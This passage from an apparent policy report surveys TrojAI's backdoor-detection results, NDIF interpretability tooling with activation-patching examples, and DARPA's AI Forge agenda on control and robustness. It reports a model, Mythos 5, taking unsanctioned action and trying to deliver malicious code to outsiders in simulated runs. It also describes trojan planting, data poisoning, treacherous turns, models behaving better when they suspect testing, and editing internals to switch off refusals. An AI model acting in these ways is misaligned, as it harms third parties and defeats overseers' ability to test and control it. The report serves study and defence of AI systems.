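These figures don't form a trend, because the models and trojans changed each time. By the original measure, the network-traffic result was hardly better than guessing. The language-model detector ranked every model correctly, but its loss was not much better than that of the first image detector, so its probability estimates were poorly calibrated.

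The winning method for language models, BAIT, came from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. It searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Once a trojaned model produces the first word of that response, it tends to continue with the rest, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model then gives one continuation an unusually high probability. In the team's own tests on 125 models, the average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for earlier methods. Three were closed OpenAI models that the team had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service, so the method does not always need access to the weights.

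The perfect score in the official round should be interpreted with more caution. The round had only 12 test models. Luck is unlikely to explain the score, because random guessing would produce a perfect ranking only once in 924 attempts if six of the models had trojans. But the trojans were all fairly simple, with a fixed phrase triggering a fixed response. The testers also included a trojaned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

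Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. This gap is serious because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. The weakness is not universal, though, since the same change lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models.

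Repairing a model was harder than detecting a trojan in it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trojan's success rate it removed by the share of the model's normal ability it preserved. A repair that cut the success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's ability would score 0.54. On the language-model leaderboard reproduced in the final report, the best entry scored 0.52, and one named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely is an unsolved problem.

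They also call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. This is hard to reconcile with several perfect scores in the language-model round, unless those scores are read narrowly. They mean much larger models, and triggers that are ideas or turns in a conversation instead of fixed phrases, and the detectors were hardly tested on either.

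### What the scores left out

NIST's *Results* page warns that the leaderboard measures a detector's performance on one set of models, not its general quality. The testers checked this by running detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others, although one team's detectors transferred better with each round.

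TrojAI's results are harder to apply to frontier models. The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and the authors list larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the subjects still to study. The results are therefore useful evidence about methods, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely a detector is to find a trojan in its newest model.

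The leaderboard also did not measure whether anyone used the detectors. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese counted more than 150 publications and said the Alan Turing Institute had used TrojAI's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Reese hoped for commercial antivirus software for models, or an organisation that would certify models before use. Papers and shared data are much better evidence of influence on researchers than on developers.

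Detectors repeatedly flagged clean models, and the testers discovered that some of these models had weaknesses nobody had planted. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that association much like a trojan. The leaderboard counted such a flag as an error, even when the detector had found a real flaw.

The testers also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. In simple simulated worlds that rewarded this behaviour, no agent learned it on its own, though the testers could easily plant it. The result was small and negative, but it addressed an important question that a leaderboard would not have tested.

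### Scores and peer review

NIST could run a method to see whether it worked, while a peer reviewer reading a proposal has to guess. Repeated tests on unseen models also make it harder for a team to overestimate its own method, and they let outsiders compare methods that researchers would otherwise have tested on different models. For a well-defined problem such as finding a planted trojan, the results of these tests are stronger evidence than a panel's opinion or a paper's own experiments.

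Peer review is better suited to questions that nobody yet knows how to score. If a researcher had proposed in 2019 to study accidental weaknesses in clean models, reviewers could have judged the idea on its merits, but the work would not have raised a score on TrojAI's leaderboard. The programme found those weaknesses anyway because IARPA also paid the testers to investigate why detectors failed. Whether a scored programme makes such findings therefore depends largely on whether its manager sets aside money for work that won't improve a score. DARPA faces that choice again in its AI Forge programme.

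Scoring also requires models whose faults the testers already know. TrojAI's testers made 19,264 models for the official rounds, but they could make fewer as the models grew. Teams received 1,000 example models to learn from in the first round and 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. A public laboratory could not make even one frontier model, so it would have to ask a developer to plant trojans in copies of its own model and let outsiders look for them.

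## Public infrastructure for examining the inside of open models

TrojAI's testers trained their own models for outside teams to inspect. Researchers can download open-weight large language models for free, but most academic laboratories cannot afford to run experiments on the largest ones, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads or funds two projects that lower this cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open-weight models that researchers can examine over the internet. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time and other resources for their own projects.

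### Why researchers study weak models

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of AI models and recorded how the largest model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available.

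Cost is one reason researchers study small models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and researchers have to divide it among many GPUs before they can start an experiment. Small models are also easier to understand. The most detailed studies trace a model's computation largely by hand, which is hardly possible with hundreds of billions of parameters, even when access to the model is cheap.

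### How an experiment runs on NDIF

A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, a free extension of the neural-network software PyTorch. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three of the model's neurons to a high value, run the prompt and save the output. With this change, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

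NNsight records these instructions before running them. The record, called an "intervention graph", lists each operation and the point where it reads from or writes to the model's computation. If the researcher adds a short setting to the code, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already running. A very large model occupies many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. These GPUs process the prompt, perform the researcher's operations at the right points and store the values the researcher asked to keep. NNsight then downloads those values, and the researcher can work with them as if the model had run locally.

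Many people can share one copy of a model this way, because each intervention affects only its own run. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model to be safe.

Sharing also saves time. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the time needed to load a model onto a researcher's own machine rose almost in proportion to its size. NDIF's models were already loaded, so sending an experiment there added only a roughly constant delay. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, running the experiment remotely was faster than running it locally, even when loading time was excluded.

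### Activation patching

Activation patching, one of the most common experiments on such a platform, tests whether a model uses a particular piece of internal information. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces an activation for every token. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with two prompts about landmarks. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

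| Run | Prompt | Score for "Paris" minus score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | +4 |
| Altered | The Colosseum is in the city of | −2 |
| Patched | The Colosseum prompt, with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run | +2.5 |

These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A difference of +4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", and −2 makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely as "Paris". The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

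share restored = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

The activation therefore restores 75% of the difference. Researchers usually repeat the experiment at every layer and for every token to map where the information matters.

### What the 75% means

The result is causal evidence, because the researcher changed one thing and the model's preference moved most of the way from Rome to Paris. A probe provides weaker evidence, because it can find information in an activation even if the model never uses that information.

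The next layer may hold much the same information and also restore 75%, so the shares need not add up to 100%, and the result does not mean that this activation contains 75% of what the model knows about the Eiffel Tower. The model may also have another route to the same answer, so the result does not prove that it needs this activation to answer correctly. To test that, a researcher would copy the activation in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether the model still answers "Paris".

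Patching also doesn't show what the activation represents. Lincroft and colleagues copied a real activation from the word "Tower" at layer 20, and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. When they translated that activation into the model's vocabulary, the closest word was "France", and "Paris" came third.

The percentage also depends on the measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the invented scores give "Paris" a probability of 98% in the clean run, 12% in the altered run and 92% in the patched run. Measured by probability, the same patch restores 93% of the difference instead of 75%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and the way researchers alter the prompt can both change the conclusion, and that some alterations seem to make the model behave abnormally. *How to use and interpret activation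 patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also warns about pitfalls in choosing a measure.

### Tracing beliefs in a story

A well-designed series of patches can overcome some of these problems. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) investigated how models track what characters in a story believe. In each story, two people fill containers with different drinks, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. Each experiment used 80 stories for which the model had answered correctly.

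One experiment tested whether the model's activation at the end of the prompt holds the name of the right drink or a marker for where in the story to find that name. In the original story, beer came first and coffee, the right answer, came second. In another story, the right answer was tea, which came first. The researchers copied the final activation from the tea story into the original story. The model should then answer "tea" if the activation held a name, or "beer" if it held a marker for the first drink, even though "beer" was not the right answer to either story.

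When the researchers patched Llama-3-70B anywhere between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer". When they patched it after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model apparently identifies which drink to look up and then retrieves its name, a process Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The "beer" answers are particularly convincing evidence of this because copying the other story's answer could not have produced them.

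The team ran Llama-3-70B on its own two GPUs but used NDIF for Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times as large. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the team lacked the computing power to repeat its most detailed tests on it. The stories were simple, and because the model had answered all the questions about them correctly, the study does not explain how models get beliefs wrong. Several of the researchers had also helped build NDIF, so their success is weak evidence that outsiders can use it easily.

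Lincroft and colleagues tested that more directly. Thirteen philosophy graduate students tried a simpler method on Llama-3.1-8B through NDIF, reading each layer's activations as words. Of the ten who finished, nine found something that looked interesting. One student looking for gender stereotypes gave the model a list of male and female job titles ending in "pilot". Several layers gave "steward" before the final layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw general conclusions about the model from such examples.

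The researchers then built PatchLens, a website that uses NDIF and lets people patch a model by dragging an activation from one prompt to another. In a study of 61 non-experts, they compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that runs the much older GPT-2. The results on how much people learned were inconclusive, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 people in the other group. NDIF can evidently spare newcomers the work of hosting a model, but they still need to learn how to design an experiment that supports a general conclusion.

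### NDIF's money, models and users

NSF announced a $9m grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. David Bau, a computer scientist at the university, directs the project, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois supplies the computers. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.2m by August 2025, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. Spread evenly, the $9m would be $2.25m a year, a small fraction of AISI's budget.

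Researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the service free of charge, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone may use NNsight on their own machines. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. The service can also load other open models on demand, including checkpoints. The named language models all date from 2025 or earlier and do not include GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that CAISI tested in mid-2026. Researchers who use only the named models are therefore studying models further behind the frontier than the best open-weight ones.

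NDIF counts more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These numbers show wide interest but may overstate use of the shared computers, because researchers also cite NNsight when they run it locally. The *NDIF* conference abstract mentions studies of how models represent concepts in several languages and how they process sentences.

Other institutions can copy the service because its software is free. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version set up at a German university with eight GPUs. Sixteen researchers, chosen from 29 applicants, tried it for about six weeks. Requests reached more than 700 in a single day, and users rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. But downloads of activations were slow, some models froze, and one 70-billion-parameter model took up five of the eight GPUs. The pilot suggests that a small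 team can run such a platform, though not one large enough for the largest open models.

### The National AI Research Resource

NDIF gives researchers access to a model that is already running, while NAIRR mostly supplies what they need to do their own computing, including supercomputer time, data, software, models and training. Some NAIRR projects run on DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois with 608 GPUs. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 132 of its 152 nodes, or 528 GPUs, as assigned to NSF and NAIRR users.

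NSF leads the programme with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. It began as a pilot in 2024 and within two years had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NSF doesn't give a budget or selection criteria in that account, so readers can't work out what an average project costs or how hard it is to win a place. NSF now wants to turn the pilot into a permanent national resource and is considering regional centres for training.

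NAIRR serves all of American science, and much of the work it supports uses AI as a tool. Of the five projects NSF highlights, one identifies farm pests, another plans treatment for cervical cancer, and a third tests how well AI systems untie knots in a simulation. The other two are closer to frontier AI safety. One studies whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, and the other is NDIF. These five projects are not a representative sample, but they suggest that expanding NAIRR would not necessarily produce much more research on the risks of frontier models.

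### The closed-model limit

NDIF cannot examine a closed model unless the developer takes part. Customers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have only black-box access, so they can't patch an activation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of their approach. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) acknowledges that secrecy protects companies' property but argues that it severely limits scientific progress.

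Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think developers could offer a similar service without giving up their weights. Activation patching would suit this well, because the company's servers could copy the activation, calculate the change in score and send the researcher that number instead of the activation itself.

Developers would still have reasons to refuse. Researchers have to know something about a model's structure to specify which activation to patch, and companies may regard that structure as a trade secret. Many small results could together reveal a lot about the model. People could also misuse the ability to change a model's internals. If changing three neurons can turn "truth" into "lie", another change might switch off a model's refusals. A company could reduce these risks by approving each researcher and limiting the operations they can run, but it would then control which questions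 outsiders could ask. AI Forge, the DARPA and NSF programme, promises universities access to frontier models.

### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

The lookback study gives some reason to think that findings from open models may apply to closed ones. The same mechanism appeared in two Llama models and in Qwen2.5-14B, which comes from a different developer and is about one twenty-ninth the size of the larger Llama. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the mechanism might arise because a model processes a story before the question appears, so it is useful to store markers that make any detail easy to find later. Closed language models that process text in order work under the same constraint, so they may well have learned a similar solution.

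However, three models are a small, non-random sample. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers release models for commercial or research reasons, not to represent the range of possible models. A closed model could differ from all the open ones in a way that nobody outside the company knows about. It may also be used differently from the way open models are studied. Many studies examine a model's choice of a single next token, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes, but people use frontier models to write long answers or work for hours as agents.

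The size of frontier models is another concern. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that neurons may mean something different in combination, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Frontier models would have far more combinations to check, because they have millions of neurons and GPT-2 XL has 307,200.

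How well a finding carries over to other models probably depends on the kind of finding. A method such as patching should carry over most easily because it needs only activations to copy, though this is less certain for models with a different design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the transfer of methods and the transfer of conclusions as separate open questions. The conclusions most likely to carry over are those about basic skills, such as looking up a detail, since many models need these skills.

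Conclusions about what a model is inclined to do transfer worst from open models to closed ones. In AISI's July cyber exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action far more often than the six other frontier models. If closed models differ that much from one another, researchers cannot learn how a particular one will behave by studying an open model. They could use an open model to develop a test for such behaviour, but they would still have to run the test on the closed model.

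Open models are better than closed ones for answering some questions. The Pythia and OLMo 2 families include checkpoints from training, so researchers can study how a mechanism develops. AISI had no such checkpoints when it investigated Mythos 5.

Developers could check for themselves whether many findings from open models also hold in their own. An NNsight experiment is a file that another laboratory can rerun, so a company could adapt the lookback study to its own model and report whether the same pattern appears. The report would reveal very little about the model's weights, but outsiders would have to trust the company that it was accurate.

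## AI Forge and its agenda for interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge is an American programme that will pay universities to study how to understand, control and defend advanced AI systems, with national security in mind. DARPA and NSF launched it with CAISI in June 2026. Its organisers have promised university researchers access to frontier models, whereas NDIF hosts only open ones. By late November they had rewritten the programme's agenda once, but its website still listed no awards.

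### From the Action Plan to 15 challenges

The programme began as a single sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The plan left open which problems to work on. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department.

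The workshop led to a list of 15 challenges, which DARPA published in *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for universities. According to the guide, companies and agencies reached a consensus on the challenges, and DARPA also spoke to the people who wrote the Action Plan. The guide does not name the companies. Each challenge has a question and a short description of the problem, but no numerical target like the one TrojAI's teams had to meet. The lack of a target gives researchers more freedom but will make it harder to judge whether a project succeeded.

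### Interpretability

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people, so the term includes work that doesn't examine a model's internals. The aim is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that help a particular person do a job, such as an officer deciding whether to trust a system's advice. XAI had a similar aim but mostly explained single decisions after the model had made them, whereas AI Forge also seeks to predict what a model will do next.

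The first challenge is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions and to predict from them how it will behave under stress. Activation patching already provides causal evidence in simple cases, such as short stories about who believes what. DARPA wants methods that work on deployed systems, where the mechanisms may change as the system operates. Researchers could also use these methods to inspect models trained on scientific data, which may have learned something that scientists have not yet discovered.

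The second challenge is to find the causes of failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. For instance, an agent may misread an instruction, save the mistake in its notes and act on it hours later. Investigators can change one step, rerun the task and see whether the failure disappears, much as AISI did when it edited the summary given to Mythos 5, but the number of runs grows quickly. For a task with 500 steps, testing each step 20 times would take 10,000 runs. If the failure depended on two steps together, there would be 124,750 pairs to consider. DARPA also wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep verifiable records, so that investigators don't have to rely on a reconstruction.

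Experts cannot analyse every model by hand, so the third challenge is to automate explanation. The explanations would cover text, images, sound and other sensor data, and would differ according to who needs them. An automated system could produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did, and people might trust the model more because of them. DARPA therefore requires continuous checking. One possible check is to test whether people who have read an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who haven't. If they don't, the explanation has not helped them understand the model.

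The fourth challenge concerns agents. Explaining one word of output does little to show why an agent took forty actions in a particular order. DARPA wants methods that trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. It suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints", patterns that identify a common kind of failure or link odd behaviour to a particular part of the training. Such a fingerprint might have helped AISI find the cause of Mythos 5's bad reasoning.

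The fifth challenge, judging scientific work done by AI, fits less naturally under interpretability. People need a way to evaluate a system that knows more than they do. Code and formal proofs are relatively easy to check, because a computer can run the code or verify the proof. It is much harder to judge whether a hypothesis is worth testing or whether a causal explanation is right, especially when the answer may take years. DARPA proposes combining expert opinion with automated judges, and testing the judges too. Each result would come with a record of the evidence for it and the errors found along the way.

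### What success in the first challenge would involve

The July incident at AISI is a good test case for the causal challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of AISI's simulated runs. A research team might believe that a certain pattern in the model's activations made it treat outsiders as part of the exercise.

The team would have to show that the pattern causes the attacks. It could weaken the pattern and rerun the scenarios. A fall in the attack rate from 60% to 10% would be good evidence if a random change of the same size left the rate near 60%. The model would also have to remain able to attack its permitted target, because making it worse at hacking would lower the rate too.

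The team would then have to predict, from activations recorded before the agent acted, which runs in new scenarios would end in an attack. If its predictions were no better than those of a monitor that only reads the model's written reasoning, looking inside the model would have added little. Anthropic's newer models, whose better behaviour AISI could not explain, would be a particularly useful test. It would be somewhat reassuring if the pattern was missing from those models. If it was present but weakened whenever a model suspected it was being tested, their good behaviour might not last in real use.

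A diagnostic for operators must also avoid too many false alarms, which is harder when failures are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and a tool catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the tasks that go well. In 100,000 tasks it would correctly flag 90 failures and wrongly flag 999 good runs, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. For 90% of them to be real, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 good runs. A tool that performs well in a laboratory, where researchers have chosen scenarios that often go wrong, could therefore be useless to an operator.

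### Control

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". AISI's control team tries to contain models whose goals may be wrong. DARPA's definition also includes giving a model the right goals, which many researchers would call alignment. Safeguard testers may count a model's refusal of an operator's request as a success, but under DARPA's definition it could be a loss of control.

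The five control challenges aim for:

- models that recognise when they are uncertain and ask for help when the stakes are high;
- a verifiable record of where each part of an AI system came from, including parts that other AI systems wrote;
- secure environments, or sandboxes, that limit what an agent can do and what information it can pass on;
- ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working;
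- evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in real use, even if it can recognise a test.

The sandboxing challenge is closest to AISI's approach, because it starts from the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy.

### Adversarial robustness

The robustness challenges concern systems that someone is deliberately trying to break. The first addresses training data, because developers train large models on so much text from the internet that, in DARPA's view, nobody can check it all. An attacker may need only a small number of manipulated files to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset, so adding more clean data does not necessarily reduce the risk. TrojAI aimed to detect backdoors in finished models. AI Forge also calls for training methods that resist poisoned data and for provable limits on how much a suspect set of files can affect a model. Researchers must state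 what kind of attack they are defending against and at which stage of training it happens.

The second challenge is to build defences that adapt, because attackers learn from their failures. An AI attacker could probe a system thousands of times a second. DARPA wants models of such an attacker's knowledge and goals, and defences that use these models to notice probing and respond. The aim is to make attacks require more time and resources while keeping the system usable. This is easier to measure than complete security, for instance by timing how long testers take to break in. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks could provide the adaptive opponent needed to test these defences.

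The third challenge concerns groups of agents that work together. An attacker who takes over one agent can use it to feed false information to the rest. DARPA wants ways for agents to cooperate safely with members they can't trust, to identify and isolate the compromised ones, and to finish the main task without them. The stated goal, systems that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure, is very ambitious. Having agents vote, for example, would give little protection if they were all copies of one model with the same weakness.

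The fourth challenge, continual learning, is the most debatable. A model that learns continually keeps learning from new data while it is in use, so an attacker who controls some of that data can corrupt the model slowly or plant a backdoor long after its developer has tested it. DARPA accepts this danger but holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, because retraining a model periodically may be too slow in a conflict. The research would seek ways to tell an attack from an ordinary change in conditions, to make a model forget malicious data without full retraining, and to prevent gradual decline. If these methods fall short, a model that keeps changing will be much harder to certify than one that stays fixed, since earlier test results may no longer apply.

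The last challenge is to measure robustness well enough to support decisions about which systems to use. This requires a shared classification of attacks, tests against attackers who adapt, and results that other testers can reproduce. An official could then compare two systems on the same evidence, which is difficult when each developer chooses its own attacks.

### How a university wins a project

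AI Forge runs through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. The nonprofit Riverside Research administers it, and the company GovSignals operates its website. A Governing Council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, has overall control, according to programme manager Marge (2026) in *Frontier AI for National Security*. The frontier companies form a Scientific Advisory Board, and there is a separate National Security Advisory Board.

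GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the selection process. A university submits a five-page summary of a project addressing one challenge. Riverside passes the submissions to the council, which invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the work, then demonstrates its results to the council. New calls should follow about every six months.

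Each university may submit only one summary per cycle. This keeps the competition manageable, but a university with strong groups in interpretability, control and robustness has to choose between them before the council sees anything. Each project's leader must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. Foreign researchers who are not permanent residents can take part, even as technical leads, but need approval.

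DARPA also wants to move quickly. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a call for universities to describe their capabilities, it asked whether they had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of selection. It expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3m or more. It capped first-cycle projects at $1.5m each, including staff and overheads but excluding computing.

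The only public funding total appears to be $40m. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Department of War press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives this figure but does not state how many years it covers or which agency will pay. If every project received the first-cycle maximum, $40m would fund 26 projects. That would be a substantial programme for universities, but it is only about half of what AISI spends in a year.

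### Access to models and ownership of results

The guide promises universities "frontier-scale compute and models", but in the first cycle researchers would use cloud services and estimate how many credits they needed for computing and for frontier models. Credits normally cover the use of a model but not access to its internals. Neither the guide nor the forum's answers to applicants mention access to a closed model's weights or activations.

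Credits would be enough for much of the work on long interactions, since that challenge rules out access to internals. They would also cover attacks on a model and many tests of agents. But they would not be enough for the causal study of Mythos 5 described above, or for DARPA's suggestion of steering a closed model through its activations. Unless a company grants deeper access, teams would have to do that work on open-weight models, as they already can through NDIF. AI Forge could still help by paying for larger experiments. It would also give researchers contacts at the companies, who could try a promising method on their own models.

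DARPA intends forum members to share intellectual property from the projects, preferably under an open-source licence, and it told universities not to respond if they could not accept this. GovSignals names Apache 2.0 as the preferred licence, which lets anyone use and adapt the software, even commercially. Foreign developers can therefore use published results too, a drawback DARPA cannot avoid if it wants other researchers to check and build on the work.

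### Progress and the second agenda

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June call, according to its programme page. By late August the forum had 129 members, all universities or other higher-education institutions. They included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Northeastern, which hosts NDIF, but not Stanford or Princeton. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that the forum listed no active projects or published results, although the first cycle had closed.

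In late November the forum's home page still showed no awards, but it may have been out of date, because it also described a schedule due on 23 October as still to come. It did show a new agenda, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth research area, AI assurance. The table is based on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

| Research area | Challenges in the second cycle |
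|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
| Control | Keep agents within authorised limits; check that they remain steerable as goals and conditions change; control autonomous research and experiments |
| Adversarial robustness | Protect missions against attackers who adapt; keep AI secure and available through attacks and disruption |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise; keep the evidence for trusting a system up to date |

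The topic of judging AI science has moved out of interpretability, where it never fitted well. The clearest addition is the challenge on autonomous research, though the earlier guide had discussed containing an AI scientist that misbehaves. Automated explanation, poisoned training data and continual learning do not appear in any of the new titles, but the broader headings may still include them.

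DARPA had planned to revise the challenges every six months because the field changes quickly. That makes sense for choosing new projects but is less helpful to a team partway through a 12-month project, whose problem may no longer be on the agenda when it presents its results. Universities also need time to hire researchers, and a group may hesitate to plan around a question that DARPA could replace before the next call.

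### Do companies neglect these problems?

The case for AI Forge is that commercial developers care most about speed and usefulness, while the military and intelligence agencies need systems they can trust under attack. DARPA argues that companies leave the resulting problems "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. NSF gives the same reason in its announcement. Marge puts it more strongly in his slides: "The market will not solve this organically." DARPA's guide gives no spending figures to support the claim of underfunding.

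The argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can move between levels of classified information, or a group of agents that keeps working after an enemy has captured some of them. But many businesses would pay for agents that stay within their permissions, resist malicious instructions and behave in use as they did in tests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on those problems, though they may stop at the reliability ordinary customers will pay for, which may be much less than an army needs.

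The companies' role in choosing the challenges raises a further doubt. They may have recommended problems so important to them that they would have paid for the research without public money. DARPA even advertises the programme to companies as a chance to use the country's best university talent. However, a company may not fund research it considers important, especially if its competitors would share the benefit. Companies are also well placed to know what they have tried and what they have no plans to try. Their presence at the workshop therefore doesn't refute DARPA's claim, but it makes the list of challenges poor evidence for it.

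A more serious concern is that the companies might have kept some topics off the list. The original 15 challenges do not cover how developers control the models they use inside their own companies, which is the main subject of AISI's control research. The omission may be innocent, since defence agencies naturally care most about systems they will use themselves. Outsiders cannot tell, because the guide contains only the challenges everyone agreed on. DARPA could settle much of the doubt by publishing the proposals rejected at the workshop.

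The conflict of interest continues after the workshop. Marge's diagram of the programme lists project selection among the exchanges between members, and companies apparently help with it, although the Governing Council makes the final choice. DARPA also tells companies that they can help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Some of the research should produce tests that officials use to decide which systems to buy or certify, so companies would be helping to design tests that their own products later have to pass. Their technical advice would probably improve the tests, but DARPA and NSF will need to make sure that someone without a product to sell makes the final decisions.

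### Other ways to pay for interpretability

The Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that also proposed a national AI laboratory, suggests a wider range of measures for interpretability in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It argues that the government should make the field a strategic priority and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. It also wants agencies to sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups so that they can look for security weaknesses in AI systems together and use interpretability to fix them. It recommends that agencies buying AI for important tasks prefer systems that people can understand.

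AI Forge covers part of the first proposal, since it funds projects in advance, much as a grant does. Advance funding suits problems that nobody can yet define precisely. A prize or an advance market commitment costs the government little if the research fails, but someone must specify beforehand what counts as success. Tax credits would reach the companies that hold the closed models, but they might also reward research those companies would have done anyway.

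The second proposal would go further than model credits if the agreements gave researchers access to the internals of closed models. The Federation also has more specific uses for interpretability in mind than DARPA does. It hopes interpretability will help developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove secrets it has memorised and block jailbreaks, without making it worse at other tasks. Existing methods for correcting facts and removing secrets often reduce a model's general performance, so success would be fairly easy to recognise.

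Changing what the government buys could have the largest effect, because it would give companies a commercial reason to do the research themselves. The Federation of American Scientists suggests counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. A less capable system could then win a contract if its buyers had better evidence of how it would behave. But agencies would need to rank systems by how well people understand them, which the Federation admits is difficult at present. A crude ranking might reward companies for the fluent but unfaithful explanations that worry DARPA. Research on checking explanations would therefore have to come first, and AI Forge could help pay for it.

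The Federation cites a 2025 industry estimate that it could take five to ten years to reliably understand how models work internally, and a forecast that AI might reach human-level general ability as early as 2027. If both are roughly right, agencies will have to decide whether to use very capable systems before anyone can explain them well. The Federation accepts that some people are sceptical of interpretability and that governments also need good evaluations and control measures, which do not depend on understanding a model completely.

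## Access to unreleased models by agreement and by law

AI Forge's researchers will mostly work with models that companies already sell. A public laboratory can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it, which British law does not require. AISI had tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements since early 2024, but in September 2026 a decision by Anthropic and then a request from the White House strained those agreements.

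### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

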